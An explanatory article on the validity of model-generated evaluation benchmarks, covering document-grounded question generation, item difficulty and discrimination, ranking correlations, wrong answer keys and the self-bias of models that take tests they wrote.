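A model that writes questions from memory can confidently produce a wrong answer key, which can then be checked only against its own memory or another model's. If the model works from a document, it can copy the answer from the text, which is much easier than recalling it, and a person or a program can compare the key with the passage afterwards. The document can also be one that no model has seen, such as a report published last week.

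A source document also lets a model write harder questions. The method in Majurski and Matuszek's *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) uses the fact that a model can write a good question about a document it has been given, even if it might not be able to answer that question without the document. A model that relies on memory can't reliably write an answer key for questions beyond its own knowledge.

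Instruction backtranslation likewise starts from existing text, but to make training data.

### YourBench

YourBench (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool from Hugging Face and the University of Illinois, turns any collection of documents into a test. It converts each document to plain text and splits it into passages where the subject changes. A model summarizes the whole document. Several models then each receive a passage and the summary, and write questions with answers. Some questions require combining facts from different parts of the document.

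Every answer must come with quotations from the passage that support it. A program compares each quotation with the closest stretch of the source:

match = 2*M* ÷ (*c* + *s*)

Here *c* is the length of the quotation, *s* is the length of the stretch and *M* is the length of the text they share. The formula has the same form as ROUGE-L, but a high score is now good. YourBench keeps a question if its quotations score above 0.85 on average, which allows small copying errors.

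This check catches invented evidence, but it doesn't establish that the evidence supports the answer. If the passage reads "A monopoly has one seller and a monopsony has one buyer", a generator could quote it word for word and still mark the wrong term as correct.

YourBench also removes questions that mean nearly the same thing. It converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups nearly identical questions. It keeps one question from each group and gives it more weight in the score if the group was large, on the theory that several models wrote questions about the same fact because it was important.

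To check the questions' quality, the team generated some from documents published after 1 March 2025, and 20 trained annotators examined 2,000 of them. Three people rated each question, and about 85% passed. They judged whether a question was clear, sensible and answerable from the document, so the pass rate is weak evidence of how many answers were correct.

OpenAI's o3 mini wrote the highest share of valid questions, 96%, but the least varied set. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied set, and 81% of its questions were valid. DeepSeek V3 did well on both validity and variety. The team suggests that o3 mini scored this way because it asked routine questions about facts that were easy to find.

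### Rebuilding part of MMLU

Shashidhar and colleagues then tried to reproduce seven MMLU subjects, including astronomy, virology and international law. They gave YourBench a few Wikipedia pages on each and asked for multiple-choice questions in MMLU's style. Each subject took less than five minutes and cost less than $2. They then tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on both versions. The averages below give each subject equal weight.

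| Model | Original MMLU subjects | YourBench version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, which the paper reports as a perfect rank correlation. (Some of the averages printed in the paper don't match its own subject scores, but averages recalculated from those scores give the same order.) However, the second, third and fourth models are less than 0.6 points apart on the new test, compared with almost 6 points on MMLU, so a slightly different set of new questions could easily have changed their order.

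Agreement within subjects was much weaker, with a Pearson correlation of 0.38 between old and new scores across all 56 combinations of model and subject. Virology and anatomy were easier for seven of the eight models, although Shashidhar and colleagues describe the new questions as consistently harder. In social science, the best model fell from 91.0% to 52.1%, and seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52%. Questions that hard may be testing small details of the chosen Wikipedia pages, or may not make sense without those pages. Someone choosing a model for a single subject could not rely on this version of the test.

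### Tests from textbooks

Majurski and Matuszek use a simpler method. Their program splits a document at its section headings. For each section, a model lists the topics that would make good questions for an expert, then writes one question per topic, with the answer and a justification. The justification only helps prevent wrong answer keys and isn't part of the test.

One study compared 13 generators on 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that already had human-written questions. A model first reworded many of the human questions to make sense without the passage and added wrong options where needed. A mixture of questions from five generators ranked the tested models much as the human questions did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 and a Pearson correlation of 0.74 between the scores. When the questions had no answer options, the rank correlation fell to 0.61.

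The mixture also protects against generators that write poor tests. Almost every model scored near 100% on the questions from GPT-4.1 mini, and these scores had a correlation of just 0.28 with scores on the human questions. Long questions seem to be part of the problem. A generator that tries to make a question clear without its passage keeps adding detail, which gives the answer away. In one of the paper's examples, the question about the year the French defended the fortress of Louisbourg also mentions the fortress's location and its role in protecting Quebec.

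Majurski and Matuszek came closest to testing general knowledge when they rebuilt six subjects of MMLU-Pro from open textbooks. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote the questions without seeing the originals. The tested models' scores on the rebuilt questions correlated with their scores on the real benchmark (Pearson correlation 0.78, rank correlation 0.83).

The two researchers then read 120 of the questions, 20 from each subject. They judged 111 to be well formed with a correct answer, and found full support in the textbook for 104. Most of those without full support either added true information that the book didn't contain or referred to the book as if the reader had it open.

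The researchers marked one generated answer key wrong, although it was true, because it went beyond the source. The textbook said that chromium in stainless steel forms "an oxide layer" without naming the compound, and the key gave the compound as chromium oxide. The question also asked what "the text" mentions, so no model could have answered it properly without the book.

In this sample 7.5% of items were faulty, the same share as in BenchMaker's smaller sample, even though BenchMaker had no source text. The two groups used different generators, subjects and standards, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. The matching rates do suggest that a source document makes answer keys easier to check but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Majurski and Matuszek propose adding a second model to look for faults while the questions are written. They consider their method unsuited, for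 now, to testing the strongest models.

### Answers that can be checked in parts or by running code

In some subjects, a problem can be checked part by part, without a source document or a model's opinion of the whole problem. CHASE, a 2025 method, builds hard problems from simpler parts that can each be verified. For example, a problem about a bakery's weekly profit might combine its sales, flour costs and wages. Checking those three answers and the calculation that combines them is easier than judging one long solution. The wording of the full problem can still be ambiguous even when every part is correct.

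InfoSynth (2026) writes programming problems and checks them by running code, as EvoEval does for the problems it rewrites. In both cases, running the code can't show whether it does what the description asks.

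## Do generated tests measure the same thing as the originals?

BenchMaker and YourBench wrote tests that ranked models much as the human-written originals did. Researchers often take this kind of agreement as evidence that a generated test can replace a human one, but it answers only one of four questions:

- Is each item valid, meaning well posed and correctly keyed?
- Are the items as hard as the originals?
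- Do the items discriminate, meaning that stronger models get them right more often than weaker ones?
- Does the whole test put models in the same order?

A set of trivial questions can be valid but useless for comparing models, while a test that is too easy overall can still rank models correctly.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Test designers measure an item's difficulty by *p*, the share of test-takers who answer it correctly, so a high *p* means an easy item. (BenchMaker's failure rate runs the other way.) An item discriminates well if the test-takers who get it right also tend to do well on the other items. The usual measure is the point-biserial correlation:

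discrimination = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) ÷ *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

*M*₁ is the average score on the rest of the test for those who got the item right, and *M*₀ is the average for those who got it wrong. The standard deviation *s* measures how spread out all those scores are. The result lies between −1 and 1.

In this invented example, six models have answered 20 other items as well as the four in the table.

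| Model | Score on the other 20 items | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| B | 16 | right | right | right | wrong |
| C | 14 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| D | 10 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| E | 8 | right | wrong | right | right |
| F | 6 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| *p* | | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Discrimination | | none | 0.82 | 0.00 | −0.82 |

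Items 2, 3 and 4 are equally hard, since two of the six models solve each one. But the two best models solve item 2, a strong and a weak model solve item 3, and the two weakest solve item 4. Only item 2 helps identify the better models. Item 4 may have a wrong answer key, in which case the strong models lose a point for answering correctly. Item 1 doesn't help rank the models because all six solve it.

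Difficulty and discrimination are therefore separate properties, as *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points out for human examinations. They are still related, and very easy items rarely discriminate well, because the factor √(*p*(1 − *p*)) falls from 0.5 when half the test-takers answer correctly to 0.3 when nine in ten do.

*Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (2026) found this pattern in questions that GPT-5 wrote for people. On average, 90.2% of participants answered them correctly, and their discrimination was 0.17. Questions from a pipeline with several generation steps were harder, with 78.6% answered correctly, and had a discrimination of 0.39.

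### CondaQA and DROP, regenerated

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) regenerated parts of two human-written reading tests and compared the new items with the originals. In both tests, a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question about it. CondaQA tests reasoning about what a negated statement implies. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as how much more one Basquiat painting sold for than another.

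Both tests also come with edited items, in which a small change usually alters the right answer. One CondaQA passage says a fire destroyed nearly all of a musician's possessions except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, the guitar burns too, which reverses the answer to whether he could use the guitar after the fire. A model that relies on superficial cues will tend to answer both versions the same way.

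GPT-4-Turbo wrote the new questions and edits. One researcher read 16 outputs from each promising prompt, judged them against the original guidelines for human writers, and revised the prompt. They then checked the best prompt on a larger sample.

| Prompt for writing questions | Valid CondaQA questions | Valid DROP questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions written for crowd workers | 25.0% | 62.5% |
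| New prompt | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| New prompt with the main filters | 68.7% | 43.8% |
| Best version, 16 questions | 81.2% | 100.0% |
| Best version, over 100 questions | 72.8% | 88.7% |

Filtering accounted for much of the improvement. GPT-4-Turbo wrote eight questions per passage, further calls to the model checked them, and the pipeline kept the first one that passed every check. Other improvements did not carry over from one test to the other. Examples of different reasoning types raised the share of valid DROP questions from 43.8% to 75.0%, but similar examples lowered the share for CondaQA from 81.2% to 37.5%.

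Validity fell in the larger samples, probably in part because the prompt that did best of several on 16 questions did so partly by luck. Anyone who checks only a small sample of a generated test is likely to overestimate its quality in the same way.

Some edits were much easier to generate than questions. In the final samples, 96.5% of the CondaQA paraphrases were valid, as were 88.6% of the edits that changed what a sentence negated, although the first prompt for the negation edits had produced no valid ones. Adding a reasoning step to a DROP question worked poorly. Generation was cheap, but the researchers still had to check 421 questions and 926 edits by hand.

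### What the researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues then asked 16 researchers and doctoral students in language processing to compare human-written and generated items, shown side by side in random order, and choose which better met the specification.

The paper reports that these judges often preferred the generated items, though the margins for questions were small. On CondaQA, they preferred the generated question in 11 pairs (35.5%) and the human one in 10 (32.3%). On DROP, they preferred the generated question in eight pairs and the human one in six, and the other pairs were tied. Generated paraphrases had a clearer lead, 32.3% to 19.3%, but for edits that added a reasoning step to DROP questions, the judges preferred the human versions, 34.4% to 18.8%.

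The generated items did much better when the researchers counted only those that both a judge and one of the paper's authors considered valid. That comparison removes the faulty generated items but keeps the faulty human ones, so it is fairer to conclude that the judges found the two kinds about equally good. Gill and colleagues think the generated items did well because they were simple and kept closely to the guidelines, whereas the human writers took more liberties.

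### Easier items, and a different order

To compare difficulty, the researchers tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on both sets. They kept only generated items that one author considered valid and for which at least two of three crowd workers agreed on the answer. For CondaQA, the table gives accuracy and the share of bundles in which a model answered the question correctly for all four versions of the passage. For DROP, it gives a score that measures word overlap with the correct answer.

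| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | Bundles, human | Bundles, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

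Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by an average of about 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. The order of the five models stayed the same on DROP but changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o moved from last to first in accuracy and Llama fell from first to last on complete bundles.

The evidence that the generated questions change the models' ranking is weaker than the evidence that they are easier. There were only 59 generated CondaQA questions and 44 complete bundles, and the five models' accuracies on the generated questions were less than 8 points apart, a difference of about five questions. A new set of generated questions could easily produce a third ranking.

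The measured gap in difficulty on DROP may also be larger than the real one. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human-written sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, so the sample was unusually hard. It scored 84.8 on the generated questions, close to its score on the full test. Gill and colleagues checked whether the sample was harder because it had a larger share of numerical answers, but the generated questions had an even larger share. The agreement filter probably made the generated set easier too, because people disagree more about hard questions.

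CondaQA is better evidence that the generated items were easier, because the models' scores on the human sample matched their scores on the full set. The human-written CondaQA questions were also longer, averaging 27 words against 18 for the generated ones. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the multi-step prompts may have made the generated questions easier. Breaking a task into small, checkable steps helps the generator write valid questions, but a model may find those questions easier to solve.

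Gill and colleagues could have kept revising the prompts until the questions were as hard as the human-written ones, but each round would have required more checking and more paid answers. Collecting answers for this one comparison cost $1,744. They recommend generated questions for cheap, large-scale checks of basic skills, and human-written questions for new tests that need to be difficult.

### BenchBench

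*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured validity, difficulty, discrimination and ranking agreement for tests written by several newer generators. The study started from four human-written benchmarks, covering computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe). It had nine settings in total, counting versions in English and Chinese and versions with and without images.

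For each setting, a program created a domain card, a structured summary of the benchmark's topics, typical terms, and rules on language and images. The generator received the card, along with quotas for topics, question formats, five levels of difficulty, and trick questions. If the first batches missed a quota, it wrote more questions. Ten models then answered every question. Programs scored the answers where they could, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the rest, about 22%. The pipeline also discarded questions that broke the required format or that a judge model found ambiguous, ill-posed or paired with a wrong answer.

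Six generators wrote items for every setting, and two others wrote items for only one setting. Together they produced 16,669 items, of which 14,893 were kept. The averages below are for the first six generators.

| Generator | Discarded items | Mean discrimination | Items with negative discrimination | Mean share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 82.6% |
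| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 81.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 80.8% |

The items were easy even for these mostly small, fast models, which answered more than 80% correctly. The share of faulty items that remained was probably small. Two people read about 150 items, and at least one reader found a fatal flaw in 3.4%. The two agreed poorly on finer ratings, such as how ambiguous an item was.

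Generators that produced more broken items also tended to write items with lower discrimination (*r* ≈ −0.62). Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their items are ambiguous or invalid, not because they separate models well. That is plausible, since even a strong model has to guess on an ambiguous item. But the correlation is based on only six generators, and most of it comes from GPT-5 mini, which is best on both measures. Among the other five, the correlation is about −0.15.

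Models' skill at writing tests was only loosely related to their skill at answering them, with a rank correlation of about 0.37 across a handful of models. The relationship looks stronger over a wider range of models. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), judge models rated tests for customer-service agents. Tests by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always scored higher than tests by Llama models, the smallest of which has a billion parameters. A strong generator is clearly better than a very weak one, but among similar models, the best at answering questions may not be the best at writing them.

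No generator was best in every setting. Qwen3-Next had the lowest average discrimination overall but the highest on Chinese computer science questions, at 0.434. Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked second overall, had 23.9% of its items discarded in that setting.

BenchBench measures ranking agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

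Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Agreement varied sharply by subject and setting. Zheng and colleagues took the reference ranking either from the original benchmark or from a consensus across the generated tests. Agreement with a consensus shows only that the generators' tests resemble each other.

### What a high correlation can hide

Papers on generated tests often report a single correlation between models' scores on the old and new tests. An invented example shows how much that correlation can leave out.

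| Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 |
| B | 50 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 55 |
| D | 70 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 78 |
| F | 82 | 75 |
| G | 84 | 72 |

Pearson's *r* between the two columns is 0.98, but the new test reverses the order of the top three models. For E, F and G alone, the correlation is −1, and a buyer who relied on the new test would choose E, the weakest of the three on the original. The overall correlation is high because the models range from 40 to 84, and both tests easily separate a model scoring 40 from one scoring 80.

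Measures based on rank come out lower. Spearman's correlation is 0.86 and Kendall's tau is 0.71, with 18 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order and three reversed. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest such measure, pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in the right order (86% here). It also checks the scores themselves, because a test can keep the models in order while shifting all their scores or squeezing them together. It computes accuracy separately for pairs that include a model the test's builder had no access to, since a builder could otherwise adjust the questions until the known models come out in the right order.

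The choice of models can greatly change how closely rankings on two tasks agree. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) compared text-classification methods on model-written documents labelled with library categories. One task was to identify a document's subject, and another was to identify its genre. The rank correlation between the two tasks was 0.450 when nine methods, all small, had finished, and 0.815 after all 24 had finished.

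The same result shows that similar rankings don't prove two tests measure the same ability. SHELF assigns subject and genre independently, and the genre task was much harder (the best score was 0.26, against 0.89 for subject), yet both ranked the methods similarly. Stronger systems tend to be better at many things, so even quite different tests will often rank systems similarly. A generated economics test could produce the same ranking as a human-written one while testing vocabulary instead of reasoning.

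SHELF also ranked methods much as tests on human-written text did. The rank correlation was 0.870 with passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and 0.765 with real library catalogue records, but the scores did not match. One reason may be that the model-written documents named their subject about three times as often as Gutenberg passages of the same length. Deleting the subject names and other label words lowered scores on SHELF by 3.4 points but hardly changed the order of the methods. A flaw that helps every method about equally can make the scores misleading without changing the ranking.

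### Agreement depends on the task

In *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) had six models from that year write test data for six existing datasets, then ranked the same models on the real and generated versions. Each test had 200 examples. For two datasets that involve recognising what a user wants, such as booking a flight, the rank correlation was 0.94 when they averaged the results over all six generators, which means that only two models next to each other in the ranking swapped places.

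The scores were much less reliable. On the flight dataset, the mean squared difference between scores on the real and generated tests was 0.06, so they typically differed by about 24 points out of 100. The generated test would have been good for choosing a model but not for estimating how often that model would be right.

Agreement was weaker for finding and labelling names in text, where a model must mark the start and end of several names in each passage. On political texts, the rank correlation was 0.71 when only exact matches counted and 0.20 when partial matches also counted. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend averaging over several generators, which is sensible when nobody knows which one is best. But averaging doesn't guarantee a good ranking, since data from Llama 3 70B alone gave 0.71 on the partial-match measure.

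Even on the same data, whether generated and human questions agree can depend on what the test compares. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) studied systems that search a collection of documents and have a language model answer from the results. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each of four datasets that already had human questions. When the researchers kept the language model and changed the search, for example from one retrieved passage to ten, the human and generated questions ranked the systems similarly. When they kept the search and changed the language model, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes partly reversed.

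The comparisons were small, covering four search settings and five language models. The difference may come partly from the kind of question. Real users asked general or vague questions, such as how many state parks Virginia has, while GPT-4o asked about specific details, such as which award an actor won at one film festival. The generated questions usually needed only one passage, which also made them easier. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the style of GPT-4o's reference answers may also have favoured some models over others.

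### When a rough ranking is enough

Defenders of generated tests can reply that few users need the exact order of the top models. In the invented example, the new test ranks the four weakest models correctly and identifies the right top three. A user who chose E instead of G would get a model that scores four points lower on the original test. A hospital with no human-written test of its own guidelines loses little by using a generated test for a first cut from 30 models to three. Majurski and Matuszek found close agreement in ranking for tests written from documents, which supports this use.

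The original ranking may not be exact either. On a 500-item test, a score of 82% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the two-point gaps between E, F and G could be noise, and it would be unfair to expect a new test to reproduce them.

A developer needs a more precise test to tell whether a new version of a model is slightly better, and for that the number of questions matters as much as who wrote them. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which an agent builds coding tests from the company's past code changes. No human-written test exists for comparison, so the agent's test must rank models of known strength correctly. Each stronger model has to lead each weaker one by at least 5 percentage points, and no model may score below 10% or above 85%. Otherwise, the agent looks for the cause and changes which tasks it includes or, as a last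 resort, the pass mark.

A test built this way could overfit to the models used to build it. To check, Shahidi and colleagues froze five accepted tests, drew new tasks, and ran models and settings not used to build the tests. GPT-5.5 solved 65.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 60.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low. Both differences were in the expected direction and larger than chance would easily explain.

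It took about 550 tasks to show GPT-5.5's lead, and even then the 95% interval ran from 1.6 to 8.9 points. With 100 tasks, the interval would be more than twice as wide and would include zero. On a deliberately easy test of 57 tasks, the models solved between 91% and 95%, and no two differed by more than three tasks.

Some items were flawed even though the rankings were good. Engineers reviewed 30 of the tasks and rated six poor, mostly because the description was unclear or incomplete. They also judged five of 58 pass-or-fail verdicts by the grading model to be wrong. In all five, the grading model had failed an agent for omitting details that the task description never mentioned. Comparing rankings can't reveal such faults when they lower every model's score by a similar amount.

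## What happens when answer keys are wrong or a model sits a test it wrote?

A faulty question can leave a ranking unchanged if it lowers every model's score by about the same amount. A wrong answer key often changes the ranking, because some models are more likely than others to make the same mistake as the key, and the model that wrote the key is the most likely to make it.

### What wrong keys do to a score

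Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key, *a* a model's accuracy on the correctly keyed items, and *m* the chance that the model gives the same wrong answer as a wrong key. When the key is wrong, matching it is the only way to earn the point, so

measured score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*

All the inputs in this table are assumed, including a wrong key on 10% of items.

| Test-taker | Accuracy on sound items (*a*) | Chance of matching a wrong key (*m*) | Measured score |
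|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 90% | 3% | 81.3% |
| Generator, equally accurate | 90% | 70% | 88.0% |
| Generator, less accurate | 85% | 70% | 83.5% |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |

The generator scores 6.7 points higher than an equally accurate model, and it would still score higher if it were 5 points less accurate. If two models have the same *m*, wrong keys shrink the gap between them by a tenth but can't change which one scores higher.

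The 3% is roughly what chance would give. A model that errs on one item in ten and picks at random among three wrong options matches the wrong key about 3.3% of the time. Real models' mistakes are less random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models gave the same wrong answer far more often than chance predicts, and that two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

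Items with wrong keys are also likely to be hard. If the unrelated model got half of them wrong and matched the key in 87% of those cases, *m* would be about 44%, the model would score 85.4%, and the generator's lead would shrink to less than 3 points. But the test would then reward a misconception that many models share, and a model that answered those items correctly would lose points.

### How often human-written keys are wrong

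Self-Instruct could train a model on data in which only 54% of examples were fully valid, but a test needs far more accurate answers. Human-written tests, the natural standard of comparison, contain many errors too.

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key gave that option. Over 9% of the 5,700 questions had a fault. The estimate for the whole benchmark is lower, at 6.49%, because the sample weights all subjects equally regardless of size. Both figures include unclear questions whose keys may be right, so they overstate *e*.

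Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of its questions and a wrong answer key in about a third. Many of these questions were easy, so the mistakes probably arose when somebody copied the answers from a textbook's quiz. According to one key, the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks is to send European and American army teams to West Africa. In formal logic, one key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although they mean the same thing.

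Gema and colleagues found that removing the faulty questions changed some rankings. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the sampled questions and first on the sound ones, but only 43 questions were sound, so each was worth more than two percentage points. They also report that GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 0.91 to 0.43 when they counted only sound questions. That can't be right, because more than four-fifths of the questions would have to be faulty, and no subject came close to that.

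Larger and more recent audits suggest that 5% to 10% is common, though they define faults differently:

- *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 Arabic test items. The share ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% between benchmarks, and about half of the removed items had a wrong key. Translated tests were especially vulnerable, because translation can change which answer is right.
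- Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that about 8% of the questions in GPQA Diamond may be invalid, according to LabIndex. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.
- FutureHouse, a research organisation, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or misleading, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Reviewers of that very hard test had spent only a few minutes on each question.

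Faulty questions matter most when scores are near the maximum. In September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol half a question behind. If 8% of the questions are invalid, only about 182 are valid, so the leader must have matched the key on at least seven invalid questions. Some of these may be ambiguous questions with a reasonable key, the model may have seen some of the answers in training, or the 8% may be too high.

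Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* describes an audit of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro that found up to 12% of questions faulty. Top models scored about 98% on the cleaned benchmarks. The summary doesn't include the auditor's name. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the auditor chose which questions to examine, because removing only questions that top models miss will raise their scores even if the answer keys are right.

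*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more careful audit of a medical test. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 questions without seeing any model's answers or knowing why a question was in the sample. Most had either divided four leading models or been missed by all twelve tested models, but 60 were questions that all twelve had solved. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every question Claude had flagged and upheld 125 of the 136 flags.

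Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that one of two tied models moved slightly ahead. The faulty questions had evidently lowered every model's score by about the same amount, as the formula predicts when *m* is similar for all of them. The audit relies on models throughout, so its judgments could share the tested models' mistakes.

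Cleaning a test thoroughly is difficult. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found invalid questions in GSM8K and in MMLU's high school mathematics that an earlier systematic revision had missed. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for faulty questions using signals based on the probabilities that models assign to the answer options. Each signal caught only two to four of the nine faulty questions that experts had marked in an MMLU sample.

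### Self-bias

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured self-bias, their term for how much a model gains from taking a test it wrote. They used BenchMaker, which several of them had worked on, to have seven models write tests matching MATH and MMLU-Pro. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model then took every test.

A model may do well on its own test simply because the test is easy. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared its accuracy with that of a group of reference models on the same questions, and used the human-written test as the baseline:

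relative score = model's accuracy ÷ average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human test

Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests, and a model scores 72% on its own test and 66% on the human one. Its relative scores are 1.2 and 1.1, so its self-bias is 0.1, or 6 percentage points here.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Some models, such as QwQ-32B, did relatively better on the human test than on the generated ones, and a statistical check suggested that they had trained on the human test's questions. This contamination distorts the self-bias of individual models but doesn't affect the two averages. The seven models were also the reference models, so their relative scores on the human test always average 1.

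### Where self-bias comes from

Yuan and colleagues tested three possible causes by changing one part of a test at a time. To measure the effect of wrong answer keys, they kept the human questions and had each model write the keys. To measure the effect of style, they had each model reword the human questions but kept the human keys. To measure the effect of question domain, a model's tendency to ask about what it knows well, they kept each model's own questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini reword them and write the keys. They used o3-mini because having people do this for every experiment was impractical.

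| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Self-bias measured on complete generated tests | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The percentages are shares of the three effects added together. In both subjects, that sum is larger than the self-bias, so either the effects overlap or the separate experiments overestimate some of them. Wrong keys are still clearly the main cause.

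Yuan and colleagues also proved that models, on average, score higher against their own keys than against each other's. Suppose two models each answer a two-option question at random, with model A choosing the first option 90% of the time and model B choosing it 60% of the time. If A writes the key and later answers the question, its two answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. For B the figure is 52%. If one model writes the key and the other answers, they match with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. The models therefore average 67% against their own keys and 58% against each other's.

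The proof doesn't depend on which option is right, so this advantage can appear even if both models are guessing. But it applies only to the average, and B scores higher against A's keys than against its own because A is more consistent. A very consistent model gains most from writing its own test.

### Correcting and pooling

SILENCER, the method Yuan and colleagues developed to reduce self-bias, uses several generators and has four steps:

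1. Each generator proposes topics and other attributes for the questions, then merges the best of everybody's proposals into its own list.
2. The generators reword one another's questions, so that no test has a single style.
3. Every generator answers every question. The one that wrote the question sees all the answers with their reasoning and can correct its key.
4. The program pools questions from all the tests, taking more from some than from others.

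In the last step, the program gives each generator an equal share of the pooled test and calculates how the models score on it. It then adjusts each share based on how closely scores on that generator's own test correlate with scores on the pool. It recalculates the pool and the shares until they stop changing, without needing a human-written test.

The table shows the average self-bias, and the Pearson correlation between models' scores on the generated and human tests. The starting values differ from those above because Yuan and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random choices of generators and reference models.

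| Version | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation with MATH | Self-bias, language | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.682 |
| + shared topics, rewording and key correction | 0.100 | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.715 |
| + pooling in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.922 | 0.008 | 0.795 |
| + pooling in adjusted shares (complete method) | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.834 |

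Across three subjects and two generation methods, correlation with human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833 and self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The complete method used about 30% more tokens.

Pooling questions from several models removed most of the self-bias. With five generators, only about a fifth of the questions each model answers are its own, and the models' advantages partly cancel out. The remaining self-bias was 0.031 with three generators contributing equal shares of the questions and 0.008 with seven.

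Pooling doesn't correct the keys, and the key-correction step helped little. o3-mini rated 87.7% of the keys correct before the full procedure and 89.2% after it. That leaves about one key in nine wrong, which is close to the 10% assumed in the first table and a higher error rate than MMLU's. A pooled test can therefore rank models fairly but give all of them scores that are too low.

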